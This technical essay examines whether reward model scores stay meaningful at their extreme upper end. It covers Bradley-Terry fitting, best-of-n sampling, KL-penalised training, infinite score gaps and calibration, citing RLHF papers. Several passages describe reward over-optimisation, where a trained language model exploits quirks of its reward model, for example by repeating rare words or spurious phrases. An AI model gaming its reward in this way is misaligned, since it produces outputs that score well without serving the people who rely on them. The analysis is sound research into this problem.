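# Do reward model scores mean anything at the extreme upper end of their range?

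## What is a reward model, and what is the upper end of its scores?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the response's score. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement, because much of what people want from an answer, such as tact or a readable style, is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. They collect people's choices between pairs of responses, fit a reward model to those choices, and use its scores to select a language model's responses or to train the model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended it to written instructions in general. For tasks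 such as mathematics, developers now also train against programs that check the answer. The most common learned reward models are those trained on pairs, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026).

Reward models learn mostly from people's comparisons of ordinary responses, but selection and training favor the responses with the highest scores. The reward model's errors therefore matter most where it has had the least training data. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward model's accuracy among high-quality responses determines the result, whereas earlier analyses related the damage done by a faulty reward model to its overall deviation from true quality.

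### From choices to scores

Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person preferred. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a language model and pick, at every turn, the more helpful and honest of two replies. The workers could also mark how strongly they preferred it. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the data used to train their reward models did not include how much better the preferred reply was.

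These choices are noisy. In the summary study, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time; Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. A training method therefore has to allow for a person sometimes choosing the worse response. The usual way to do so is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

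P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. It gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

To build the network, developers usually start from a trained language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal representation of the finished text into one number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the data, the loss

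−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, identifies this as logistic regression on score differences.

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 people in 100 would choose A. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeller chose B, it is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same losses, so the scale has no fixed zero. The next training step raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the other, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.18 if the labeller chose A and 0.82 if the labeller chose B. The loss contains no term for responses outside the comparison data, so their scores depend on how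 the network generalises.

### Selecting and training on scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model being improved, called the base model, produces n responses to a prompt. The reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that the more expensive tiers of commercial chatbots often use related techniques.

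To measure how far this moves the output, we can rank all the responses the base model could give to a prompt by score and assign each a position u between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest), so that an ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The highest of n samples lands below a given position t only if all n of them do, which has probability tⁿ. Its position therefore has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1 when n is large. Its average position is n/(n+1), or about 0.985 for n = 64 and 0.9999 for n = 8,192.

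Researchers express the same shift as a KL divergence, a measure, in units called nats, of how far one distribution of outputs has moved from another. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made them. Here that is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)). Since log u averages −1/n among the winners, the result is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n,

or about 3.2 nats at n = 64 and 8.0 nats at n = 8,192. Many papers used this formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, because a language model has a finite set of possible responses and may produce the same one twice. If it can give just two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula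 is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below 1. At n = 8,192 no single response may then have a probability anywhere near one in 67 million, a condition that a long essay should meet easily and a yes-or-no answer cannot.

The other main use is reinforcement learning, which changes the base model itself so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Writing π0 for the base model and π for the model in training, they maximise

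average score − β·KL(π‖π0),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those that the reward model saw in its own training.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the solution in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π0) − r/β. Apart from a constant, that quantity is the KL divergence between π and the distribution

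π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β),

where x is the prompt, y the response and r the score. A KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so this exponentially tilted version of the base model is the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads it as an update of beliefs, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On that reading an error in a score is an error in the evidence, and the exponential magnifies it.

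The smaller β is, the larger the effect. If two responses' scores differ by 1.5, the tilt multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by e^1.5, about 4.5, when β = 1, and by e^15, about 3.3 million, when β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, a response that the base model gives a million times less often than its usual answer would become about three times as likely as that answer if it scored 1.5 higher. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce responses that no realistic number of samples from the base model would have turned up.

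Training runs do not generally reach the optimum. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight at 0.001 and typically saw divergences below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 of a point from the score, and they suspected it might be unnecessary. At the optimum, a weight that small would make the model almost always give the single highest-scoring response. In such a run, how high the scores climb depends mostly on when the researchers stop training.

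### Three places that count as the upper end

The nearest upper end is the top of the comparison data, meaning the highest few per cent of the scores that a reward model gives to responses people have compared. Where this lies depends on how researchers gathered the data. Bai and colleagues collected about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with an early model, 52,000 with a model whose replies were mostly the best of 16 samples, and 22,000 with models already trained by reinforcement learning. When they scored all three batches with their final reward model, the later batches scored progressively higher and included responses in an upper range that the earliest batch had barely reached.

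The highest score among many ordinary samples is a different kind of upper end, because it is relative to one prompt. The base model produces every candidate unaided, and the winner is unusual only in its rank. On a hard prompt, it may score lower than a mediocre response to an easy one. But comparison data contain few responses that rank this high. The 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released contain at most about 130,000 responses. If all of these had been independent samples from one base model, about 16 would have ranked in the top 1/8,192 for their prompt, and the chance of even one comparison between two such responses would have been about one in a thousand. A reward model that picks the best of 8,192 samples is therefore making distinctions for which its training data probably contain no examples.

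Only training or deliberate search can reach scores beyond both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that best-of-n stays close to the base model. Each step of reinforcement learning instead starts from the model that the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate. Lambert gives the example of responses that repeat rare words because some quirk of the reward model's training led it to reward them. The same run can reach such scores on one kind of prompt and not on another. In an early experiment by Bai and colleagues, the trained model's scores on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies rose to the upper tail of the matching comparison data, while its scores on requests for help stayed well within the ordinary range.

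The "high-score region" includes every response that a reward model scores near or above the highest-scoring responses in its comparison data, whether the response came from a person, sampling or training.

### What a top score could mean

At minimum, a high score could mean that a response is better than lower-scoring responses to the same prompt. Researchers measure this with accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of response pairs that the reward model and the true reward put in the same order. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a reward model that separates every good response from every bad one by a thousandth of a point can be perfectly accurate. It is also an average over the pairs the researcher chose, so accuracy on a test set with few excellent responses reveals little about whether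 the model ranks those responses correctly against each other. Best-of-n depends only on rank order, since any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the same response on top.

A score difference could also give the correct preference probability. If response A leads response B by 1.5 points, about 82% of people should choose A. A reward model is calibrated when these implied probabilities match people's actual choices. Calibration is a stronger property than correct order, because a model could always score the preferred response higher and still imply a probability that is far too high. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of score differences because the tilt exponentiates them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these differences also add. If A leads B by 1.5 and B leads C by 1.5, then A leads C by 3.0, and about 95% of people should prefer A to C, even if nobody has ever compared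 them. A claim that a very high-scoring response would beat a typical one 99 times in 100 is often inferred from a chain of such comparisons. Bai and colleagues therefore trusted scores only within the range where they had checked calibration.

The strongest interpretation of a score is that it measures absolute quality, so that a 6 is excellent whatever the prompt. Developers sometimes use scores as if this were true. Lambert describes two ways of choosing responses for further training, using an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the best response to each prompt keeps one that scored 0.6 for the fifth prompt. Taking the five highest scores overall keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The second method treats scores for different prompts as comparable, although the training pairs only compared responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation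 to Emergence* advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility, and Bai and colleagues call such scores "not directly meaningful". Papers that report absolute scores first have to choose a reference point. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

### Over-optimisation and the gold reward

Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was unclear how far they could push their reward model's scores before the scores became useless, because the model had limited capacity and had seen a modest number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. Over-optimisation occurs when pushing scores higher lowers true quality, typically after a stretch in which both rose together. If a score climbs by three points while quality improves only a little, the score exaggerates the improvement, but over-optimisation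 begins only once quality falls. Lambert also distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised language model does get better at earning high scores, even on new prompts, but those scores do not accurately measure quality.

To observe the turning point, researchers need to measure true quality at every stage, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the judge, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality. They sampled pairs of responses from a base model and labelled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. This gave them 100,000 artificial comparisons. They held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train new reward models of 3 million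 to 3 billion parameters. They could then select outputs with one of these new models, or train against it, and measure the gold reward of the results without more human judgements.

With this method, experimenters can measure the true reward exactly because they define it as the gold reward. The labels are more consistent than human ones, since the response with the higher gold reward is always labeled as the better one, however small the difference. But the gold reward is itself the score of a network trained on a finite set of human choices. A fall in gold reward shows that the smaller reward model has diverged from the source of its labels. Only human judgments can show whether people would agree with the gold reward on the same strange, high-scoring outputs.

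## What does the size of a score tell us?

A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, and the zero can differ from one prompt to the next. If we add an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the score of every response to that prompt, the gaps between those scores stay the same, and so does the training loss. A reward model could score every poem ten points higher and every answer about tax ten points lower and fit the same comparisons equally well. Best-of-n would still pick the same winner for each prompt. The optimum of penalised reinforcement learning would not change either, because the factor exp(c(x)/β) multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt and cancels when we scale the probabilities to sum to one. But selecting the highest-scoring responses across all prompts, as in Lambert's second method, would keep bad poems and discard good tax advice.

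### The zero and the unit

Statisticians who rate sports teams with the Bradley-Terry model have the same problem and solve it by convention. They usually set one competitor's score to zero or make all the scores sum to zero, as Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) describe in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. One such convention is enough only if the comparisons connect all the items. If each item is a point and each comparison is a line between two points, we must be able to travel along the lines from any point to any other. The choice probabilities then determine every score up to a single shared constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If the points form separate groups with no lines between them, each group has its own constant, and more comparisons within the groups cannot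 show how scores in one group compare with scores in another.

The training data for reward models consist almost entirely of isolated pairs, because each response is usually compared with only one other, once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with the public arena where people vote between the answers of rival chatbots. In the arena, 130 language models had 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 each on average. In reward model data, N responses give about N/2 comparisons. Linking them all would take at least N − 1, and estimating N separate scores reliably takes on the order of N log N. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would link the pairs, provided people can judge which of two responses, say a poem and an answer to a tax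 question, is better for its own prompt.

The unit of the scale comes from an assumption about how people disagree. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each response has a true value r, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick A over B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function. If it follows a standard normal distribution, the share is Φ(r_A − r_B), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The normal version is the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model.

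Ordinary comparisons can hardly distinguish the logistic curve from the normal curve. If we stretch the normal curve so that both give the higher-scoring response an 88% chance of winning at a gap of 2 on the logistic scale, they differ by less than one percentage point at every smaller gap. But at a gap of 8, the logistic curve predicts that the lower-scoring response will win about once in 3,000 comparisons, while the normal curve predicts about once in 800,000. Sun and colleagues attribute the usual choice of the logistic curve to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience, but neither reason gives much support for using it at such large gaps.

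Under either curve, the gap between two scores measures how many people would agree on the better response, which can differ from how much better it is. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly everyone will pick the other, so the gap will be large even though the mistake matters little. Two very different answers to an ethical question may split annotators evenly and receive the same score.

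### When the order is enough

Best-of-n only requires a reward model to rank responses correctly. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks responses as the true reward would, so that its score is a strictly increasing function of the true reward. They argue that a developer who only needs the correct ranking can drop the Bradley-Terry model. One of their alternatives is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without the other response as input, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

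Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to errors in the size of scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on the penalised optimum as halving β, so a developer can correct a wrong unit by tuning β. But tuning β can't correct errors in the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Suppose three responses should score 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model gives them 0, 1 and 10. The order is right, but optimising with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the third response against the second by e⁹, about 8,100, while the true scores would multiply them by about 2.7.

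Averages also depend on the size of the scores. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing between a risky action, which is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and one that is always mediocre. Knowing the order of the three outcomes is not enough to tell which action is better. The same problem arises when a language model is trained to raise its average score and a bold writing style produces some excellent answers and some terrible ones.

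### Why large gaps are hard to measure

We can estimate the gap between two responses by asking many people to choose between them. The precision of the estimate depends on the Fisher information, which for one Bradley-Terry comparison is σ(gap)·σ(−gap). This term appears in the formula Wu and colleagues use for the uncertainty of estimated scores. It equals p(1−p), where p is the probability that people choose the higher-scoring response. The standard error of the gap after n comparisons is about 1/√(n·p(1−p)), which gives the following numbers of comparisons.

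| True gap | People choosing the higher-scoring response | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 230 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.00034 | 12,000 |

A comparison between two responses whose scores differ by 8 carries about 750 times less information about the gap than a comparison between two with equal scores. Nearly everybody chooses the higher-scoring response, so the estimate depends on the few who don't. If 3 people in 10,000 choose the lower-scoring response, the estimated gap is 8.1. If 2 do, it is 8.5, and if 4 do, it is 7.8. The order of two such responses is easy to learn because almost every label is right, but the size of the gap is hard to estimate. Sun and colleagues find the same factor in their error bound for neural reward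 models, where the error in a gap grows in proportion to 1/(p(1−p)) and p is the probability that one response is chosen over the other. They advise comparing responses that lie close together.

We therefore usually estimate a large gap by adding small ones. With three intermediate responses, each 2 points above the last, about 610 comparisons would measure a gap of 8 as precisely as 12,000 direct comparisons. This reduction depends entirely on the Bradley-Terry assumption that gaps add.

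Bai and colleagues doubted that reward model scores are meaningful at the extreme upper end of their range. They warned that if A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, the implied gap of 4 between A and C may be wrong even when both smaller gaps are calibrated, and they expected the true gap to be smaller. Careless labelling alone would have this effect. If annotators decide one choice in ten by a coin flip and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, they choose the better response 84% of the time instead of 88% when the true gap is 2, so the gap looks like 1.68. Four such steps add up to 6.7, which implies that people would prefer the better response 99.9% of the time. In a direct comparison of the two ends of the chain, they would choose it only 95% of the time, because half of the coin flips, or one choice in twenty, would go to the worse response.

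Bai and colleagues raised this point as one of three possible reasons why their reward model had overestimated how much crowdworkers would come to prefer the language model during reinforcement learning. To check it, they discarded the sizes of the scores, kept only which response the reward model scored higher, and recomputed the ratings of successive versions of the language model from these wins and losses. This made little difference. A mismatch between the prompts used in training and the conversations workers held explained much more of the error. Failures of addition were therefore a minor problem over the range those versions covered, though more of them could accumulate over a longer chain.

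### How fitting produces extreme scores

The fitting procedure produces some very high scores. If a response wins every comparison it appears in, raising its score always makes the recorded choices more probable, so its maximum-likelihood score is infinite. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that all the scores are finite if and only if, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Reward-model data almost never meet this condition. When each response appears in only one comparison, every chosen response has no losses and every rejected response has no wins.

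If we could adjust each response's score freely, the gap in such a pair would grow for as long as training continued, so its final size would depend on the length of the run. The growth would slow, because each training step changes the scores less as the predicted probability approaches 1. Once the gap is large, it grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 points.

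Regularisation, meaning a penalty on large scores or a prior belief that they are small, makes the best-fitting gap between two scores finite and also determines its size. Suppose A has beaten B once, and the gap has a normal prior centred on zero. If the prior has a standard deviation of 3, the best-fitting gap is about 1.6, which implies that 83% of people prefer A. If the standard deviation is 10, the gap is 3.4, which implies 97%. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the drift of predicted probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a KL penalty to keep the optimum finite.

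*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how one unlucky comparison can corrupt the top of a ranking. In its example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The third option has a 0.27 probability of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the fit places it infinitely far above the first, despite the 1,000 other comparisons. A language model trained hard enough against these scores will then always choose the third option.

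Stopping training early limits this problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent makes each option's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. The score of an option compared once can therefore move only a little, while that of an option compared hundreds of times can move far. This helps explain why developers often train for just one pass through the comparison data, as Bai and colleagues did. Iterative data smoothing is meant to have a similar effect over longer training. After each pass, it moves every label part of the way towards the reward model's current prediction. Labels for rare comparisons move towards one half before the scores have changed much, whereas frequent comparisons change the scores before their labels have moved far.

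Zhu and colleagues trained reward models on the human-dialogue data of Bai and colleagues, using a larger, 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. The reward model trained without smoothing began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, and when a language model was trained against it, gold reward fell within a few thousand steps. With smoothing, gold reward kept rising. The language model had only 125 million parameters. Zhu and colleagues do not rule out that systematic bias in the preference data contributes as well as noise.

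Near-unanimous preferences cause a related problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. It fits the language model itself to the comparisons and treats β·log(π/π0) as the score. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, question whether scores can replace pairwise preferences, as such methods assume. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises their argument as saying that DPO overfits when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, and that the KL penalty stops having any effect. The penalty fails because, in the tilted distribution from the previous section, an infinite score gap gives the losing response a probability of zero for every value of β, which sets the penalty's strength.

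This can happen even when the population is not unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation, which pulls the gap towards a fixed finite value. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), they found in a toy problem that DPO could overfit and that the new loss avoided this.

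In a neural reward model, all responses share the same weights, so the network cannot raise one score without affecting others. This keeps the gaps between scores finite only if some comparisons contradict others. If the final linear layer already orders every training pair correctly, doubling its weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss, so the best fit again has infinite gaps. Rare features are a particular risk. If 1,000 irrelevant phrases each appear in five comparisons, on one side only, about 31 of them will be in the chosen response all five times by chance. The data then place no limit on the weights for those phrases, and a search for the highest score will favour responses that contain them.

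### When no single scale fits

These problems would arise even if some set of scores could reproduce people's choices perfectly, and often none can. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that such scores exist exactly when each response can be given a positive number h such that the odds of choosing A over B equal h(A)/h(B). For three responses, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore multiply to 1.

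Preferences that run in a circle break this rule. A may beat B on accuracy, B may beat C on warmth, and C may beat A because it is shorter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Milder violations are also likely because scores can vary in fewer ways than preferences can. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own preference probability, but ten scores provide only nine independent gaps, as a count in Fang and colleagues' survey implies.

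Pukdee and colleagues also prove that, in such cases, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the data. Pairs that people rarely compare hardly affect the result, and pairs of very high-scoring responses are among the rarest. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. If the data contain almost no comparisons of A with C, the best fit puts A 1.7 points above C and predicts that 84% of people prefer A to C, when only 30% do.

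More data will not remove the error that arises when people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000. When the choices followed the model, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When the choices did not follow it, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the learned scores converged to the same values in both cases.

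Pooling annotators also hides disagreement between them. If half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the pooled gap is zero, just as it would be if nobody had a preference. Fang and colleagues cite a result that two types of annotator can almost always be identified from pairwise choices when there are at least five items and the data cover every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices from mixed annotators cannot identify the underlying types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary, which is too strong as a general rule. But reward-model data cover far too few pairs to meet the condition Fang and colleagues describe, so in practice a pooled score cannot show whether a response pleases everyone moderately or one group a great deal.

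### Can shared features bridge the islands?

One reply to the argument about islands is that a reward model computes scores from features of the text, which recur across prompts, rather than estimating a separate number for each response. From a comparison of two recipes, the network can learn to score clear steps highly, and it can then do the same for a repair manual. Sun and colleagues make this their main defence of the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a neural network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true reward up to an additive constant.

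The proof gives only limited assurance about large gaps. The error bound contains the factor 1/(p(1−p)), and it also shrinks more slowly with more data as the number of features grows. With 4,096 features, a common number for mid-sized language models, and moderate smoothness, a million times more data would reduce the bound's main term by less than 1%. Reward models evidently learn much faster than that, so real preferences must be simpler than the worst case, and the theorem does not explain why the models succeed. Shared features also leave c(x) undetermined when all comparisons are within prompts, because a feature of the prompt alone, such as whether it requests a poem, has the same value for both responses and cancels from the difference in their scores.

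Pukdee and colleagues provide a way to test the reply by generalising the idea of a connected graph to any family of scoring functions, including neural networks. For any two functions in the family, they divide how much the functions disagree about the score gaps in the training comparisons by how much their scores disagree across the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio. If it is near zero, two reward models could fit the comparisons almost equally well and still rank the test responses differently. They prove that the error bound grows as connectivity falls. In simulations with a small neural network, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but accuracy was sometimes poor even when connectivity was high.

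They then trained linear scoring layers on real data, using fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. They tested all the layers on responses from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, and used another reward model's ranking as the correct order.

| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity to the test data (×10⁻⁴) | Test pairs ordered correctly |
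|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (dialogues of Bai and colleagues) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The reply is partly right. All four scoring layers did far better than chance, although three were trained on no comparisons from the test collection, so features carry information between islands. They carry more when the training comparisons vary in the same ways as the test responses. The two datasets with the lowest connectivity gave the lowest accuracy, although HH-RLHF did slightly worse than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having almost four times its connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish a general relationship between connectivity and accuracy.

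These results concern the order of ordinary responses. The sizes of the gaps between scores look much less trustworthy. On the logistic curve, an average gap of 9 to 11 points implies near-certainty that the higher-scoring response is better, yet the scoring layers put 18 to 26% of the test pairs in the wrong order. For high scores, the relevant connectivity would be to very high-scoring responses, and features that rarely or never differ between training responses would lower it.

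### Learning strength from other signals

If binary choices contain too little information about how strong a preference is, annotators may supply it in other ways. They tend to answer faster and agree with each other more when the choice is easy. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to use such signals without assuming a formula that connects them to score gaps. The method first groups comparisons whose signals are comparable, such as those by one annotator, since some people are slower than others. It then ranks the comparisons in each group from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest, and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to those ranked higher.

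The training loss extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. Each entry in a ranking is a comparison with a predicted gap, the winner's score minus the loser's, except for a dummy entry that has a fixed gap of zero and takes last place. The model picks entries one at a time with probability proportional to e^gap. Suppose a group has two comparisons with predicted gaps of 1.7 and 1.0. The chance of picking the stronger one first is e^1.7/(e^1.7 + e^1.0 + 1), or about 0.60. The chance of then picking the other before the dummy is 0.73, so the full ranking has probability 0.44. Training raises this probability. When a group has only one comparison, the loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

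Kaufmann and colleagues cite a classical result that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing how the differences between scores rank by size determines the whole scale except for its zero and its unit. In principle, data on these rankings could therefore determine the relative spacing of scores, which choices alone determine only through the assumed logistic curve.

The authors measure how well a model recovers gap sizes, separately from how often it orders pairs correctly, by correlating the absolute sizes of the predicted and true gaps across many pairs of items. On synthetic data with simulated response times, ResponseRank did better than the Bradley-Terry model on both measures. It matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61 to 83% of the data.

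On real text, the results depended on how preference strength was measured. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. Ranking comparisons by how much the four agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry baseline. Response times did not help, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent filling in reasons and ratings. Annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

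The success of agreement fits the earlier point that a Bradley-Terry gap measures consensus. Four votes on the same pair give a rough estimate of p, which the gap is supposed to represent. A single vote can't provide that estimate, but four votes cost four times as much to collect. The real-text experiments test only the order of responses because no one knows the true gaps between real answers, so the correlation can't be computed exactly. Four votes are also too few to measure extreme gaps well, since annotators will usually be unanimous whether the true gap is 4 or 8.

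## Do people still prefer the higher-scoring response when both scores are high?

Infinite gaps and broken chains of comparisons are reasons to distrust the size of scores near the top, but they don't show how often a reward model picks the wrong response there. Researchers can measure that by showing people pairs of high-scoring responses and comparing their choices with the scores. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that their reward models were well calibrated overall, but picked the response people preferred less often when both responses had high scores.

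### How researchers measure calibration

To draw a reliability curve, a researcher sorts test pairs into bins by the predicted probability that people will choose the higher-scoring response, then plots how often people did choose it in each bin against that prediction. If the reward model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, so people choose the higher-scoring response in 80% of the pairs for which the model predicts 80%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains that points below the diagonal mean the model is overconfident.

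The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. In the form given by *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), it is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N)·|predicted_b − observed_b|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b of the N pairs fall into bin b, and the two terms between the bars are the bin's average prediction and its observed rate. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 pairs have an average prediction of 60%, and people agree with 58% of them. For another 300 the figures are 80% and 77%, and for the last 100 they are 95% and 85%. The ECE is then 0.012 + 0.009 + 0.010, or 3.1 percentage points. The last bin has by far the largest error but contributes less than a third of the total.

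Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, point out a problem with measuring calibration on pairs. If the prediction is the probability the reward model gives to the response people chose, every prediction above 50% is correct by definition. They instead enter each pair twice, once in each order, and predict whether the first response won. This gives the same ECE as using the probability of the higher-scoring response.

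A reward model can also have a low ECE when it barely distinguishes better responses from worse ones. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair. Since each pair appears in both orders, the first response wins half the time, and the ECE is zero. Shen and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they flipped 30% of the labels in the UltraFeedback training data. The ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the noise pushed the predictions towards 50%, while the reward models kept at least 93% of their accuracy with clean labels.

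The main weakness of these measures for high scores is that they group pairs by the gap between the two scores, regardless of how high the scores are. A pair scoring 1 and 3 goes in the same bin as a pair scoring 7 and 9. Suppose a bin has an average prediction of 80%, and one pair in twenty consists of two very high-scoring responses. If people agree with the reward model on 81.5% of the other pairs but only 52% of the high-scoring ones, the bin's overall agreement rate is 80.0%. The reliability curve looks perfect at that point, even though the scores barely predict which of two very high-scoring responses people prefer.

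Other summaries of the same bins have this weakness too. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which studies reward models for individual steps of reasoning, reports an average calibration error that gives every bin equal weight. This keeps common predictions from outweighing rare ones, but a rare prediction here is one with a rare gap between the two scores, whether or not both are high. The paper also uses a "positive Brier score" that counts only overestimates, which would suit testing whether top scores exaggerate quality. A researcher would still have to compute it only on pairs in which both scores are high.

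### Accuracy falls as both scores rise

Bai and colleagues held back 35% of their comparisons to get a large enough test set, and plotted how often people chose the higher-scoring response against the gap between the two scores. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, so people agreed with them somewhat more often than the scores implied. The plot can't show whether calibration changes as both scores rise, because its horizontal axis is the gap between them, though Bai and colleagues later cite it as evidence that calibration gets worse at higher scores.

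Their second test looked at how high the scores were. They first shifted each reward model's scores to have the same average on held-out data, so that models of different sizes could be compared. Then they kept only the pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

A third result supports the same conclusion. Their final reward model chose the response people preferred in 74% of test pairs from the earliest language model, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% of pairs from models already trained by reinforcement learning. This reward model had trained on all three kinds of data, so the drop isn't simply due to unfamiliar kinds of response. But the last kind was also the scarcest, with 22,000 of about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons.

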